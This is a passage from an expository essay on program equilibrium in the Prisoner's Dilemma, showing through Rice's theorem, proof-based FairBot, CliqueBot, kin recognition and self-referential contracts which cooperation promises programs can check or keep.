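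The proof depends on a proof system that treats the two moves symmetrically. Its axioms state that one of the moves has the code number 0 and the other has 1, without settling which is which. Exchanging C and D in every line of a proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length. This means a search for a proof of at most k characters succeeds for a statement exactly when it succeeds for the statement with C and D exchanged. So p plays C against q exactly when the transpose of p plays D against the transpose of q.

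Let q be the transpose of p. Exchanging C and D a second time restores the original text, so the transpose of q is p. Whenever p plays C or D against q, q plays the other move against p.

This catches TitForTatBot, which the contrary program doesn't. TitForTatBot and a contrary program built from it would run each other without end. But the transpose of TitForTatBot runs its opponent against DefectBot and copies the result. When the two meet:

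- TitForTatBot runs the transpose against CooperateBot. The transpose runs CooperateBot against DefectBot, gets C and copies it, so TitForTatBot cooperates.
- The transpose runs TitForTatBot against DefectBot. TitForTatBot runs DefectBot against CooperateBot, gets D and copies it, so the transpose defects.

The transpose of FairBot(k) is CupodBot(k), which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Critch, Dennis and Russell left the result of a match between the two as an open problem. The two programs must make opposite moves, and FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues prove this for every k in their system. In their language, then, every program fails the "if and only if" claim against some opponent with the same proof limit.

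### How a random choice avoids the contradiction

ε-grounded FairBot promises something slightly different: to cooperate with probability ε + (1 − ε)q if the opponent cooperates with probability q. Let N now be the program that runs ε-grounded FairBot on N's own text and does the opposite, and let p be the probability that ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with N. The run inside N uses fresh random bits, so N cooperates with probability 1 − p. The two instructions of ε-grounded FairBot then give

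p = ε + (1 − ε)(1 − p),

and solving for p gives

p = 1/(2 − ε).

Following the chain of runs gives the same result. The chain ends when a run of ε-grounded FairBot cooperates outright, and each run of N on the way back up reverses the move. The original program cooperates if the number of reversals is even, which has probability ε + ε(1 − ε)² + ε(1 − ε)⁴ + … = 1/(2 − ε).

With ε = 0.05, ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with probability 0.513 and N with probability 0.487. These values satisfy the promise, since 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.487 = 0.513. N's author gets 2.05 on average, less than the 3 they would get if N cooperated, and the other author gets 1.95.

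There is no contradiction because a probability of 1/2 equals one minus itself, whereas no move is its own opposite. The small chance of cooperating outright raises the solution slightly above 1/2. The promise is weaker as a result, because it holds exactly for the probabilities, but the two programs' actual moves still differ in about half of their matches.

If N runs ε-grounded FairBot several times to estimate p more accurately, the runs multiply, as they do in games with three players, and the match will probably never end. With two runs and ε = 0.05, the chance that N ever halts is about 0.3 percent.

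### "I always cooperate" as a question about every program

The programs that always cooperate form a behavioural class, so Rice's theorem covers them too. Here the undecidability doesn't depend on programs that run for ever, or on opponents that do the opposite of what somebody predicts. For any program M without input, let WatchBot(M) play as follows against an opponent whose text has n characters:

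1. Run M for n steps.
2. Defect if M has stopped by then, and otherwise cooperate.

WatchBot(M) runs the program M for one step per character of its opponent's source code, then defects if M has stopped and cooperates otherwise, so it halts against every opponent. If M never stops, WatchBot(M) always cooperates. If M stops after a million steps, WatchBot(M) cooperates with every opponent whose source code is shorter than a million characters and defects against the rest. A method that could tell whether a program always cooperates would therefore solve the halting problem, even if it only had to work for programs that always halt. Test matches don't help much, because a WatchBot that defects against long programs will pass every test if the test opponents are too short.

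A similar construction shows why no procedure can confirm every fellow of P. One can build a program that plays like P unless M stops within n steps, in which case it plays the opposite move. This program computes the same function as P exactly when M never stops. A procedure that confirmed every fellow of P would therefore confirm that M never stops whenever that is true. Running M alongside the procedure would then settle the halting problem.

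Some programs that always cooperate can't be proved to do so in a given system. Let M search the proofs of Peano Arithmetic for a contradiction. Peano Arithmetic is sound, so M never stops and WatchBot(M) always cooperates. A proof in Peano Arithmetic that WatchBot(M) always cooperates would amount to a proof that Peano Arithmetic is free of contradictions, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. An opponent that searches for such a proof in Peano Arithmetic will therefore never find one, whatever its proof limit.

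This difficulty affects an opponent who wants to recognise every program that always cooperates, including those written to obscure this behaviour by making it depend on an unsolved problem. It doesn't affect a programmer who writes CooperateBot.

### Only if, and if and only if

A program can satisfy the claim "I cooperate only if my opponent cooperates with me" without recognising every opponent that cooperates with it. The set of opponents it cooperates with only has to be a subset of those that cooperate with it, and a decidable set can be a subset of an undecidable one. DefectBot's set is empty, CliqueBot's contains a single text, and FairBot(k)'s contains every opponent for which it finds a proof of cooperation. A halting program can satisfy this "only if" claim or the "if" claim that CooperateBot satisfies, but not both.

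An author can keep improving an "only if" program but can never complete it. CliqueBot wrongly defects against its contrary program, which always cooperates. The author can fix this by writing a new program that stores the contrary program's text and cooperates with that program as well as with its own copies. The new program still satisfies "only if", but it has its own contrary program, which also always cooperates and which it wrongly defects against. The author can add that program's text too, but each new version will have another contrary program.

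The author of an "only if" program loses nothing when it misses a contrary program, because defecting against a program that cooperates anyway earns 4 instead of 3. The author does lose when it misses an opponent that would have cooperated in return for cooperation. If neither program recognises the other, both authors get 1 instead of 3.

### Which claims a general method can check

A general method for checking a claim has to work for every program that might make it. The claim is "decidable" if some method always gives the right answer. It is "confirmable only" if some method can eventually confirm it whenever it is true, but no method can eventually refute it whenever it is false. It is "refutable only" if the reverse holds, and "neither" if no method can do either. In the table, "it" is the program that makes the claim, and the last column assumes that this program halts on every text.

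| Claim | Arbitrary programs | Halting programs |
|---|---|---|
| One match: "It cooperates with q", for one named q | Confirmable only | Decidable |
| All opponents: "It always cooperates" | Neither | Refutable only |
| A textual class: "It cooperates with exactly the programs that have an 'a' in fifth place" | Neither | Refutable only |
| Only if: "It never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it" | Refutable only | Refutable only |
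| If and only if: "It cooperates with exactly those who cooperate with it" | Neither | Decidable, because it is always false |
| Fellows: "It cooperates with exactly those who compute the same function" | Decidable, because it is always false | Decidable, because it is always false |

A run that ends in cooperation confirms that a program cooperates with a particular opponent, but if the program may run for ever, waiting can't refute the claim. One defection refutes the claim that a program always cooperates, but WatchBot shows that no method can confirm this claim whenever it is true. If the program may also run for ever, no method can refute the claim whenever it is false. Delay(M) with CooperateBot as G always cooperates exactly if M stops, so such a method would have to recognise every M that never stops, which is impossible.

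The same two constructions settle the claim about a textual class. One program runs M before testing for the "a", and the other tests for it but reverses its move once M has stopped.

The "only if" claim is refutable for arbitrary programs, because a counterexample consists of two completed runs, one in which the program cooperates and one in which its opponent defects. The claim isn't confirmable for arbitrary programs. For example, a program might cooperate if M stops within as many steps as the opponent's text has characters, and defect otherwise. This program is unexploitable exactly when M never stops. FairBot's author can still prove the claim for FairBot.

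The entry "neither" for "if and only if" comes from two versions of the copier. The first runs M before copying its opponent, so the claim is true exactly when M stops. The second copies its opponent if M hasn't stopped within n steps and defects otherwise, so the claim is true exactly when M never stops.

### Proofs, cautious tests and finite lists

The lecture notes *Rice's theorem* summarise the theorem by saying that telling what a program does from its source code is "either trivial or impossible". This is right about a single method that has to work for every program, but the proofs for Tit For Tat and ε-grounded FairBot are possible and nontrivial.

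A program can also use a test that is sometimes wrong. The same lecture notes explain that bug-finding software exists in practice because it is imperfect, missing some bugs and sometimes reporting bugs that aren't there. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the program's author can choose which kind of mistake to allow. A test that requires a proof of cooperation errs only by rejecting cooperative opponents. A higher proof limit makes these rejections rarer but can't eliminate them.

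Cooper and colleagues use a cautious test of this kind in their scheme with shared random numbers. They want a program to detect and punish another program whose move depends on private random numbers. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its output depends on them, so the test checks whether the program reads its private numbers during the run. A program that reads such a number, multiplies it by zero and then cooperates fails the test, although its move isn't random. Programmers can easily avoid this by writing programs that don't read private numbers they don't need. Passing the numbers on to another program doesn't count as reading them.

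Rice's theorem concerns the infinite set of all programs. If the opponents come from a finite list, every class of them is decidable, because a program can store the right answer for each opponent's source code. Somebody has to work out those answers first, and they may not hold for a longer list. If the list contains only CooperateBot, DefectBot and FairBot(k), with a large enough k, FairBot cooperates with exactly those who cooperate with it. In the library of eight programs that Duclaux and colleagues analysed, FairBot and its opponent make the same move in five of the eight matches. In two others, the result depends on an unsolved question about the length of proofs. In the remaining match, CupodBot cooperates and FairBot defects, so adding CupodBot to the list of three makes the claim false.

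## Cooperating with programs whose text matches

A halting program can cooperate with exactly the members of a class if the class is decidable, and the easiest decidable classes to find are those defined by a program's text. Rice's theorem does not apply to them, because both of its proofs need a program's membership to depend on what the program does. One such class is the programs whose fifth character is an "a". Delay(M) has the same fifth character whether or not M stops, so testing that character doesn't reveal whether M stops. A program can also test its own fifth character and then behave unlike everything else in the class, but the test is still correct because the program's text hasn't changed.

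A class of programs defined by their text can include one program and leave out another that plays identically. Widening the class reduces this problem but never eliminates it.

### CliqueBot

The narrowest useful class of opponents contains only programs with the same text as the program itself. CliqueBot checks for this with one comparison, then cooperates if the texts match and defects otherwise. McAfee, Howard and Tennenholtz each came up with this program. Tennenholtz writes it as "IF P1 = P2 then DO (1,0); ELSE DO (0,1)", where P1 and P2 are the two players' texts and the numbers are the probabilities of cooperating and defecting.

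Two copies of CliqueBot form a program equilibrium because an author who submits any other text gets at most 1 instead of 3. This can be checked without working out what the replacement would do. CliqueBot is also unexploitable because it cooperates only with a copy of itself, which cooperates too.

Howard imagines a tournament with five CliqueBots and five DefectBots in which each program plays the other nine once. With the payoffs used here, each DefectBot gets 9 points. Each CliqueBot gets 3 from each of its four copies and 1 from each DefectBot, for a total of 17.

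Identical programs can make different moves. In Tennenholtz's general version, each program can look up which player it belongs to, and the shared text contains a table with a strategy for each player. To reach the payoffs of 3.4 and 1.8 from the earlier example, the table has player 1 cooperate with probability 0.6 and player 2 always cooperate. Both authors submit this text. If one submits anything else, the other's program defects, so the deviator gets at most 1. For games with more players, the table also lists the strategies the others use to hold each possible deviator to the minimax payoff.

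### How small a difference breaks the match

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one program is enough to make CliqueBot defect. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld gives the examples of an extra space and of a program written as "if the two programs are different, defect, else cooperate". That program implements the same idea as CliqueBot, but the two defect against each other.

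Programmers who can talk beforehand can make their programs match by agreeing on a text. Oesterheld thinks this is much harder for people who write their programs independently, perhaps at different times, and especially if the programs do other things besides playing this game.

A program could instead store a list of texts to cooperate with. Barasz and colleagues note that its programmer has to choose texts that will cooperate in return. CliqueBot's text doesn't qualify, because the program with the list is not a copy of CliqueBot. Two programmers can make a list work if they plan together. Howard describes a pair of programs, P and Q, that recognise and cooperate with each other, although neither recognises its own copies. But the programmers have to do all the reasoning about which programs deserve cooperation before the match, and their programs won't cooperate with any they didn't think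 of.

Howard also considers the objection to CliqueBot that two players with the same program may be one individual, in which case there is no dilemma. Howard replies that a program could compare only the subroutines that the two programs use for the Prisoner's Dilemma. The programs could then differ in everything else and still cooperate. They could even keep records of earlier games, as long as the subroutine didn't consult those records.

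### A shared opening

Comparing subroutines is safe only if the opponent really uses the subroutine found in its text. One way to make sure is to put the shared code at the very beginning. Let BLOCK be a fixed piece of code that does the following:

1. If the opponent's text begins with BLOCK, output C and stop.
2. Otherwise, continue with whatever comes after BLOCK.

BLOCK needs its own text for the comparison, and it can rebuild that text from a stored copy, as Howard's BASIC program does. To join, an author copies BLOCK and writes anything after it.

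When two of these programs meet, each runs BLOCK, finds BLOCK at the start of the other's text, outputs C and stops. Neither reaches the rest of its code, so the proof that they cooperate is equally short however long or unreadable that code is. Infinitely many programs begin with BLOCK, and checking whether a program does takes at most one comparison per character of BLOCK.

BLOCK has to come first because a program can contain code that it never runs. Suppose a program's first line outputs D and ends the program, and BLOCK comes after it. The program would pass a test that looked for BLOCK anywhere in the text, but it would defect.

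One objection is that an author could change what BLOCK means. In C, the line "#define COOPERATE DEFECT" makes the compiler replace the first word with the second in all the code that follows. If an author puts this line before BLOCK, BLOCK defects instead of cooperating, but the program fails the test because its text no longer begins with BLOCK. Putting the line after BLOCK doesn't affect BLOCK. JavaScript doesn't give the same protection, because a function declared at the end of a program can replace an earlier one of the same name, even for calls near the top. BLOCK would therefore have to avoid calling anything that later code could redefine. Both texts must also run on the same interpreter, or the same words could produce different moves.

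Another objection is that a program with BLOCK can't defect against others that have it, so an author who leaves BLOCK out might exploit programs whose remaining code cooperates too readily. Suppose everyone else uses BLOCK, and a share s of them follow it with CooperateBot's code while the rest follow it with DefectBot's. An author who also uses BLOCK gets 3 in every match. An author who submits DefectBot gets 4 against the first group and 1 against the second, or 1 + 3s on average, which is more than 3 only if s is above 2/3. If everyone puts DefectBot's code after BLOCK, a program without BLOCK gets at most 1 against them, and any two programs with BLOCK form a program equilibrium.

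The authors still have to settle on the same BLOCK. If they can't talk beforehand, they could all choose the shortest one that works in the language, taking the alphabetically first if there are several. Using two different blocks one after the other doesn't help. The program would cooperate with opponents that begin with its second block, but those opponents would find the wrong block at the start of its text and run their remaining code, which may well defect.

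### Strings that only announce cooperation

Filan, who took part in a tournament on the prediction-market site Manifold, recalls that many entries searched the opponent's text for a string that meant "I will cooperate with you" and cooperated if they found it. Filan adds that this doesn't quite make sense if you think about it hard. Whether a program contains a given string is decidable, so an entry can cooperate with exactly the programs that do. But finding the string doesn't verify that the opponent will cooperate, because the string may be in a comment, which the interpreter skips, or in an instruction whose effect the next instruction cancels.

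In the tournament on Manifold's page *Which <=240 character program wins the iterated prisoner's dilemma?*, one entry was exploited by a program whose code contained the text it searched for. Programs had at most 240 characters and played matches of up to 100 games, setting a variable r to 1 to cooperate or to 0 to defect. The exploited entry cooperated whenever its opponent's code contained "r = 1". The other program began with "r = 1;" but immediately gave r a new value, using a rule that made it defect against 13 of the first 14 entries, including the string-searching one. The string-searching program cooperated in every game of their match and scored nothing. It finished the tournament with 55 points, fewer than the 57 of the program that always defected, while the program that exploited it scored 75 and came fourth out of 42.

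*Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* describes another tournament, in which the best three of 21 programs ignored the other player's source code and moved at random. The winner was biased towards defecting.

Howard compares this kind of problem to the green-beard effect in biology. A gene might give its carriers a conspicuous label, such as a green beard, and also make them help anyone who has the label. A mutant that has the beard but lacks the helpfulness receives help without giving any. Howard's self-recognising program is not vulnerable to such mutants, because its label is the gene itself. The same is true of BLOCK, because the text that opponents look for is the code that makes the program cooperate.

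### Programs with a common ancestor

Nakayama widens CliqueBot's class by allowing changes that don't affect what a program does. The definition uses a finite set of redundant instructions, which have no effect when added to the end of a program. The *descendants* of a program w are w itself and every program made by appending any number of these instructions to w. Two programs are *kin* if they are both descendants of the same program. With two redundant instructions to choose from, a program has 2ⁿ descendants with n instructions added.

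A simple procedure decides whether x and y are kin. It removes redundant instructions from the end of each text until none is left there, then compares what remains. It always ends because the texts are finite. The remaining text is the program's *ancestor*, and two programs are kin exactly when they have the same ancestor. Kinship is therefore an *equivalence relation*: every program is kin to itself, the order of the programs doesn't matter, and if x is kin to y and y is kin to z, then x is kin to z. It divides all programs into groups that don't overlap.

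Nakayama's own proof of decidability uses code numbers. Adding instructions to a program gives it a larger number, so a common ancestor of x and y can't have a larger number than either of them. That leaves finitely many candidates to try. Nakayama later extended the argument to other ways of producing descendants, as long as a halting program can recognise the descendants, no descendant has a smaller number than its ancestor, and whenever two sets of descendants overlap, one contains the other.

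Because kinship is decidable, the recursion theorem gives a program e that cooperates with exactly its own kin, which makes it a *kin-recognising program*. The construction is the same as for CliqueBot, with "is kin to" in place of "is the same text as". Every program y that is kin to e is also kin-recognising. The two differ only in redundant instructions and have the same outputs, so y cooperates with exactly the kin of e. These are also the kin of y, because kinship is an equivalence relation. Any two kin of e therefore cooperate with each other.

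### An example with one redundant instruction

Suppose that SKIP is the only redundant instruction, and let K₀ be a kin-recognising program whose text doesn't end in SKIP. Let K₁ be K₀ with one SKIP added at the end, and K₂ be K₀ with two. K₁ and K₂ both contain K₀'s instructions, including whatever K₀ uses to reproduce its own text. When they meet:

- K₁ removes two SKIPs from the end of K₂'s text and is left with K₀'s text. This matches the text it reproduces, so it cooperates.
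- K₂ removes one SKIP from the end of K₁'s text, finds the same match, and cooperates.

The self-reference inside K₁ and K₂ still leads to K₀'s text rather than their own, which is harmless because all three have the same ancestor. If K₁ plays against CooperateBot with five SKIPs added at the end, it removes them, finds CooperateBot's text, and defects. K₁ also defects against a version of K₀ with a comment in the middle, because it removes only trailing SKIPs.

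### The look-alike that its kin-recognising twin exploits

K₀'s fellows are the programs that compute the same function as K₀, and all of its kin are fellows. Because the set of kin is decidable and the set of fellows is not, the two sets must differ, so at least one fellow is not kin.

Nakayama derives the odd consequence that for every kin-recognising program K₀, there is a program z that has the same outputs but is not its kin. Like K₀, z cooperates with all of K₀'s kin, but they defect against it, so its author gets 0 while theirs get 4. In a match with its own copy, z defects because it is not kin to K₀.

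A SKIP in the wrong place can produce such a z, though the proof doesn't specify what z looks like. Suppose that SKIP also has no effect at the start of a program, and let z be SKIP followed by K₀. It has the same outputs as K₀ and still uses K₀'s text in its comparison. When z meets K₁, it removes the SKIP at the end of K₁'s text, finds K₀, and cooperates. K₁ finds no SKIP at the end of z's text, which doesn't match K₀'s, so it defects.

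The same accident can happen with CliqueBot. Howard mentions that anyone can create a new type of self-recognising program by inserting spaces into a line of the BASIC program and changing the corresponding DATA line to match. If someone forgot to change the DATA line, their program would still recognise the original and cooperate with it, but the original would defect.

This mistake is harmless if the rules give each program its own text as an input. The program with the extra SKIP then compares its opponent's text with its own altered text, so it cooperates with exact copies of itself instead of with the original programs, which would defect against it.

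Nakayama attributes the altruism to the limits of computation. If programs could recognise all their fellows, K₀ would cooperate with z, and no look-alike could be exploited.

### Evolutionary stability

A program P is *evolutionarily stable* if two copies of P form an equilibrium and, whenever another program Q does as well against P as P itself does, P does better against Q than Q does against its own copy. A small number of invaders then can't spread through a population of copies of P.

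The table gives the payoff to the program in each row, based on Nakayama's payoff matrix.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | Kin-recognising program | Look-alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Kin-recognising program | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Look-alike | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The kin-recognising program is the only evolutionarily stable program in this table. DefectBot is not stable because both programs score 1 against DefectBot, but against the kin-recognising program, its own copy scores 3 while DefectBot scores 1.

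Nakayama also proves that the group as a whole is stable. Any two members get 3 from each other, while every member defects against outsiders, so an outsider gets at most 1 against a member. An outsider is therefore never an equally good reply, and the proof needs no further check.

The group can also grow from small numbers. If a share s of the population belongs to it and the rest are DefectBots, members average 3s + (1 − s) = 1 + 2s and DefectBots average 1, so members are ahead however small s is. If the rest are look-alikes instead, members average 4 − s and look-alikes 1 − s, a difference of 3 at every value of s. Nakayama concludes that cooperation among kin can evolve but that one-sided altruism dies out.

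### Groups with different ancestors

Two kin-recognising programs with different ancestors defect against each other, so each scores 1 instead of the 3 it would get if both cooperated. This can happen even when two people wrote the programs from the same description and only chose different variable names. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of CliqueBots to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". Kin recognition makes the cliques larger, but programs from different cliques still defect against each other. With ten cliques of equal size, a program meets its own kin in about a tenth of its matches and averages 1.2.

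Evolution reduces the number of groups by favoring larger ones, even when their members follow the same rule. If one group makes up 90 percent of the population and another the remaining 10 percent, members of the larger group average 2.8 and members of the smaller one 1.2. The larger group takes over and is then stable.

Nakayama regards defection between groups as a natural consequence of cooperation based on kinship, since real individuals who aren't related may not cooperate either. Programs that defect against each other still score lower than if they had both cooperated. A program can't avoid this by cooperating with exactly the kin-recognising programs of all groups, because Nakayama shows that no halting program can recognise them all.

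## Cooperating with every program that keeps the same promise

Two kin-recognising programs with different ancestors defect against each other, although both keep the promise "I cooperate with exactly my kin". Both would do better with a promise to cooperate with every program that makes the same promise. One candidate is to cooperate with all kin-recognising programs, whatever their ancestors. Nakayama correctly concludes that no halting program can do this, but the proof has a gap.

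### Recognising every kin-recognising program

A halting program that cooperated with exactly the kin-recognising programs would decide which programs are kin-recognising. Nakayama concludes from Rice's theorem that no program can do this, since some programs are kin-recognising and others aren't.

Rice's theorem only covers sets of programs defined by their outputs, and Nakayama's look-alike z shows that this set isn't one. The look-alike makes the same move as the kin-recognising program K₀ against every opponent, but only K₀ belongs to the set, because z defects against its own copy and no kin-recognising program does that.

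Rice's theorem does apply to the larger set of kin-recognising programs and all programs that behave identically to them. That doesn't settle the original question, because an undecidable set can have decidable subsets.

An adapted version of the second proof of Rice's theorem closes the gap. Suppose that a halting program H could correctly answer, for every text, whether it is a kin-recognising program. By the recursion theorem, an author could then write a program E that does the following:

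1. Run H on E's own text.
2. If the answer is "yes", defect.
3. If the answer is "no", cooperate with E's kin and defect against everyone else.

H misclassifies E whichever answer it gives. If H outputs "yes", E defects against everyone, including its own copy, so E isn't kin-recognising. If H outputs "no", E follows the kin rule, so E is kin-recognising.

Nakayama also states that no procedure can list all the kin-recognising programs and that none can list all the other programs. The theorems cited for this are relatives of Rice's theorem and again concern behavioural classes. A different construction proves both statements. For any program p that takes a text as input, let KinAfter(p) play as follows:

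1. Run p on the opponent's text.
2. If p stops, cooperate if the opponent is kin to KinAfter(p), and otherwise defect.

Inserting p into a template mechanically produces the text of KinAfter(p). If p stops on every text, KinAfter(p) follows the kin rule against everyone. If p runs forever on even one text, KinAfter(p) never moves against the opponent with that text. So KinAfter(p) is kin-recognising exactly when p is a halting program.

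Suppose some procedure could confirm every kin-recognising program. Applying it to KinAfter(p) for all p in parallel would produce a list p₁, p₂, … of all halting programs. Treat their inputs and outputs as numbers, and let q be the program that runs pₙ on input n and adds 1 to the result. Then q is also a halting program, so it is some pₘ on the list. But then q's output on input m would have to equal itself plus 1, which is impossible.

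Suppose that a procedure could confirm every program that is *not* kin-recognising. For a program M without input, let p ignore its own input and run M. If M never stops, the procedure would confirm this. Running M alongside the procedure would therefore solve the halting problem.

The reduction also works in the other direction. To test a program e, let p run e on each text and stop only if e makes the move that the kin rule requires. Then p is a halting program exactly when e is kin-recognising, so recognising kin-recognising programs is just as hard as recognising halting programs. Nakayama notes that the problem of recognising halting programs arises before anyone plays, because admitting only programs that always move to a tournament would require an outside umpire who can do what no computer can.

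Even if all entrants halt, no method can confirm every kin-recognising program, because a variant of WatchBot can follow the kin rule until M stops and then reverse its move. But one wrong move refutes the claim that a program recognises kin.

For cooperation to be mutual, the promise has to cover the program that makes it. An umpire who knew all the answers wouldn't remove this requirement. A program that cooperated with kin-recognising programs from every group would cooperate with opponents that aren't its kin, so it wouldn't be kin-recognising itself. All the kin-recognising programs would then defect against it, and its author would get 0.

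### The promise taken literally

A program might claim, "I cooperate with every program for which this same claim is true." If X is the set of programs that satisfy this claim, then a program belongs to X exactly when it cooperates with every member of X.

One proposal for such tournaments calls this *property X*. The property is appealing because anyone who knows that two programs have it can conclude that they cooperate, without reading more of their code. Programs that begin with the same BLOCK cooperate for a similar reason, and property X was meant to extend the idea to programs that share no text.

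But no set X fits the description. Nakayama mentions a program, here called AntiCliqueBot, which is CliqueBot with C and D swapped. It defects against its own copies and cooperates with everyone else. If AntiCliqueBot is in X, it has to cooperate with itself, which it doesn't. If it is outside X, it cooperates with every member of X, so it belongs in X.

Dropping half of the definition removes the contradiction but also most of the benefit. If the only requirement is that members cooperate with each other, many sets qualify, and the smallest is the empty set. If instead every program that cooperates with all members has to be a member, then AntiCliqueBot must be a member, and membership no longer guarantees cooperation.

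A stricter promise, "I cooperate with exactly the programs of which this same claim is true, and defect against all others", also leads to a contradiction. All programs that kept it would make the same moves, and any program with the same outputs would keep it too. Each would therefore cooperate with exactly the programs that have the same outputs as itself, which no program can do. But if no program kept the promise, DefectBot would keep it, because it cooperates with no program.

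### Contracts that refer to each other

Laws sometimes contain promises like these. *Definable and Contractible Contracts* (Peters and Szentes, 2009) gives the example of people who live in one American state and work in another. Pennsylvania exempts workers who live in another state from its tax if that state has a "reciprocal" agreement. The other state's law can't exempt Pennsylvanians unconditionally, because Pennsylvania would then have no reason to exempt that state's residents in return, so it has to set the same condition as Pennsylvania's. Written out in full, such a law exempts the residents of any state that exempts the residents of any state that exempts …, without end.

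The simplest solution is to add the word "reciprocal" to the language and stipulate that two states using it exempt each other. Peters and Szentes object that this assumes the desired result. Celik and Peters, in *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design*, note that several other papers avoid the regress by restricting which contracts players can write. Peters and Szentes instead allow any contract that can be written in the language of arithmetic, and show that "reciprocal" can already be defined in that language.

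Their construction gives every text a code number. Let T be the following text, with a blank wherever x appears:

*Cooperate if the other contract's number is the number of the text that results from writing x in the blanks of text number x. Otherwise defect.*

T also has a number, t. Writing t in T's blanks produces a finished contract, R, which cooperates with the contract that results from writing t in the blanks of text number t. Text number t is T, and filling its blanks with t gives R, so R cooperates only with exact copies of itself. R has to refer to itself indirectly because a contract can't generally contain its own number. Inserting the number changes the text, which changes its number.

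R makes the same moves as CliqueBot. The same method can produce pairs of different contracts that check for each other, and it works for any number of players. As in Tennenholtz's scheme, if only one player submits something other than the planned contract, the others punish that player.

Peters and Szentes prove that, if players don't randomise, these contracts can support exactly the outcomes that give every player at least their minimax payoff. No player can get less, because anyone may submit a contract that leaves all their actions open and then choose the best reply to what the others have committed to. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this allows mutual cooperation and mutual defection but rules out the outcome with payoffs of 0 and 4. The published version, Peters and Szentes (2012), also titled *Definable and Contractible Contracts*, also characterises the possible outcomes when players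 have private information. In that case, contracts can support fewer outcomes than a central mediator could.

The contract avoids the endless regress by requiring an exact match, so a state that passed the same law in different words would get no exemption.

### Recognising players that do the same thing

A contract or program that ignored such differences in wording would have to recognise whether two texts do the same thing. *Can A Turing Player Identify Itself?* (Levine and Szentes, 2006) proves that no program can decide this for arbitrary pairs of programs. This also follows from the fact that, even when one program is fixed, no program can decide which others do the same thing as it.

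Block and Levine (2012), in *Codes of Conduct, Private Information, and Repeated Games*, conclude that a program has to recognize its opponent by the opponent's code, not by what that code does. They demonstrate this with a short Windows command-line script that uses the system's file-comparison command to check whether its opponent is a copy of itself.

They also consider checks that make mistakes, such as comparing only a random sample of lines. Suppose that a check wrongly reports a difference between two copies with probability f, and correctly reports a real difference with probability g. The two programs' checks are independent. With the payoffs used here, two copies that defect whenever the check reports a difference get 3 − 2f each. An author who submits DefectBot instead gets 4 − 3g on average. The copies therefore form an equilibrium if

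g ≥ (1 + 2f)/3.

Sampling never finds a difference between true copies, so f is 0 and the check has to catch at least a third of all deviations. If a rival can make the program always defect by changing a single line, the check must sample at least a third of the lines. Sampling saves time, but it doesn't help the program recognise the same rule when it is written differently.

Peters and Szentes think contracts have an advantage over programs here. Their contracts are *definable*, meaning that an arithmetical statement fixes a contract's move for every input, even if no program can compute that move. Levine and Szentes's result concerns only what programs can compute, so Peters and Szentes suggest that a definable contract can cooperate with every contract that describes the same function as a given contract c, even if it is written differently.

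This fails if the other players may submit any definable contract. Suppose an arithmetical statement Same(n) correctly expressed that contract number n describes the same function as c. Filling in blanks as before, an author could write a contract that plays like c if Same is false of its own number and makes the opposite move to c if Same is true, so Same would be wrong about this contract either way. This is a version of Alfred Tarski's theorem that no arithmetical statement can define truth in arithmetic. The error doesn't affect Peters and Szentes's theorem about outcomes, because its proof uses only contracts that compare texts, and programs can carry those out.

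Their suggestion works if all the other contracts are programs. "These two programs produce the same output on every input" is an arithmetical statement, so a definable contract can use it. But by Rice's theorem, no program can carry out that contract, so the contract is outside the class it recognises, just like the program that would cooperate with all kin-recognising programs.

### Reasonable programs

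Replacing truth with provability avoids the contradiction. One proposal calls a program *Reasonable* if it provably cooperates with any program that can be proved Reasonable in Peano Arithmetic. A Reasonable program doesn't have to recognise every program that keeps the promise, only those for which a proof exists. Programmers then have an incentive to make their own programs Reasonable and to make that easy to prove, unless they expect to win the other programs' cooperation and defect anyway.

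A common objection is that this condition doesn't settle which programs are Reasonable. Let A and B be two CliqueBots with different texts. The condition holds if A is the only Reasonable program, since A provably cooperates with itself, and it holds for the same reason if B is the only one. But A and B can't both be Reasonable, because they defect against each other.

Requiring the set to be *maximal*, meaning that no other program can be added, does not determine a single set. The set containing only A is maximal because A defects against every other program, and the set containing only B is maximal too. In principle, one can build a maximal set by going through all programs in some order and adding each one that provably cooperates with its own copy and with every program added so far, provided that those programs also provably cooperate with it. The result depends on the order, and if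 A comes first, no other program is added.

Choosing the set with the most members doesn't help either. If the language has redundant instructions, every group of kin-recognising programs is infinite, and it is maximal because its members defect against all outsiders. Nakayama describes kin recognition as a logically maximal extension of CliqueBot, but that leaves infinitely many maximal groups. Requiring the set to include CooperateBot doesn't narrow the choice to one. Two programs with different texts could each cooperate only with CooperateBot and their own copies. Each would form a maximal set with CooperateBot, and the two programs would defect against each other.

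All these examples treat the definition as a condition that members have to meet. It becomes much more restrictive if every program that meets the condition also counts as Reasonable. CooperateBot provably cooperates with everyone, so it is then Reasonable, and every other Reasonable program has to cooperate with it. This excludes CliqueBots and kin-recognising programs. Peters and Szentes's method of filling in blanks also produces a statement R(x) that Peano Arithmetic proves equivalent to

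"Peano Arithmetic proves that x cooperates with every y for which it proves R(y)".

Only one property fits this description. Suppose R and R′ both fit it. If Peano Arithmetic proves that R and R′ agree on all programs, it also proves that this is provable, and hence that exactly the same programs are provably R and provably R′. The two definitions are then equivalent, so R and R′ agree. Peano Arithmetic can carry out this argument itself, so it proves "if R and R′ provably agree, then they agree". By Löb's theorem, it therefore proves that they agree.

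Any two programs with property R cooperate, because Peano Arithmetic can verify the proof that makes R true of a program. But a Reasonable program that halts can be exploited by its contrary program. Let x be a halting program and N its contrary program. If x defected against N, N would cooperate with everyone, and the record of a single run would prove it, so N would be Reasonable. A Reasonable x can't defect against a Reasonable program, so it cooperates with N, N defects, and x's author gets 0.

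A program can avoid this by searching without limit for a proof that its opponent is Reasonable and cooperating once it finds one. This program is Reasonable and unexploitable, but it searches forever against DefectBot.

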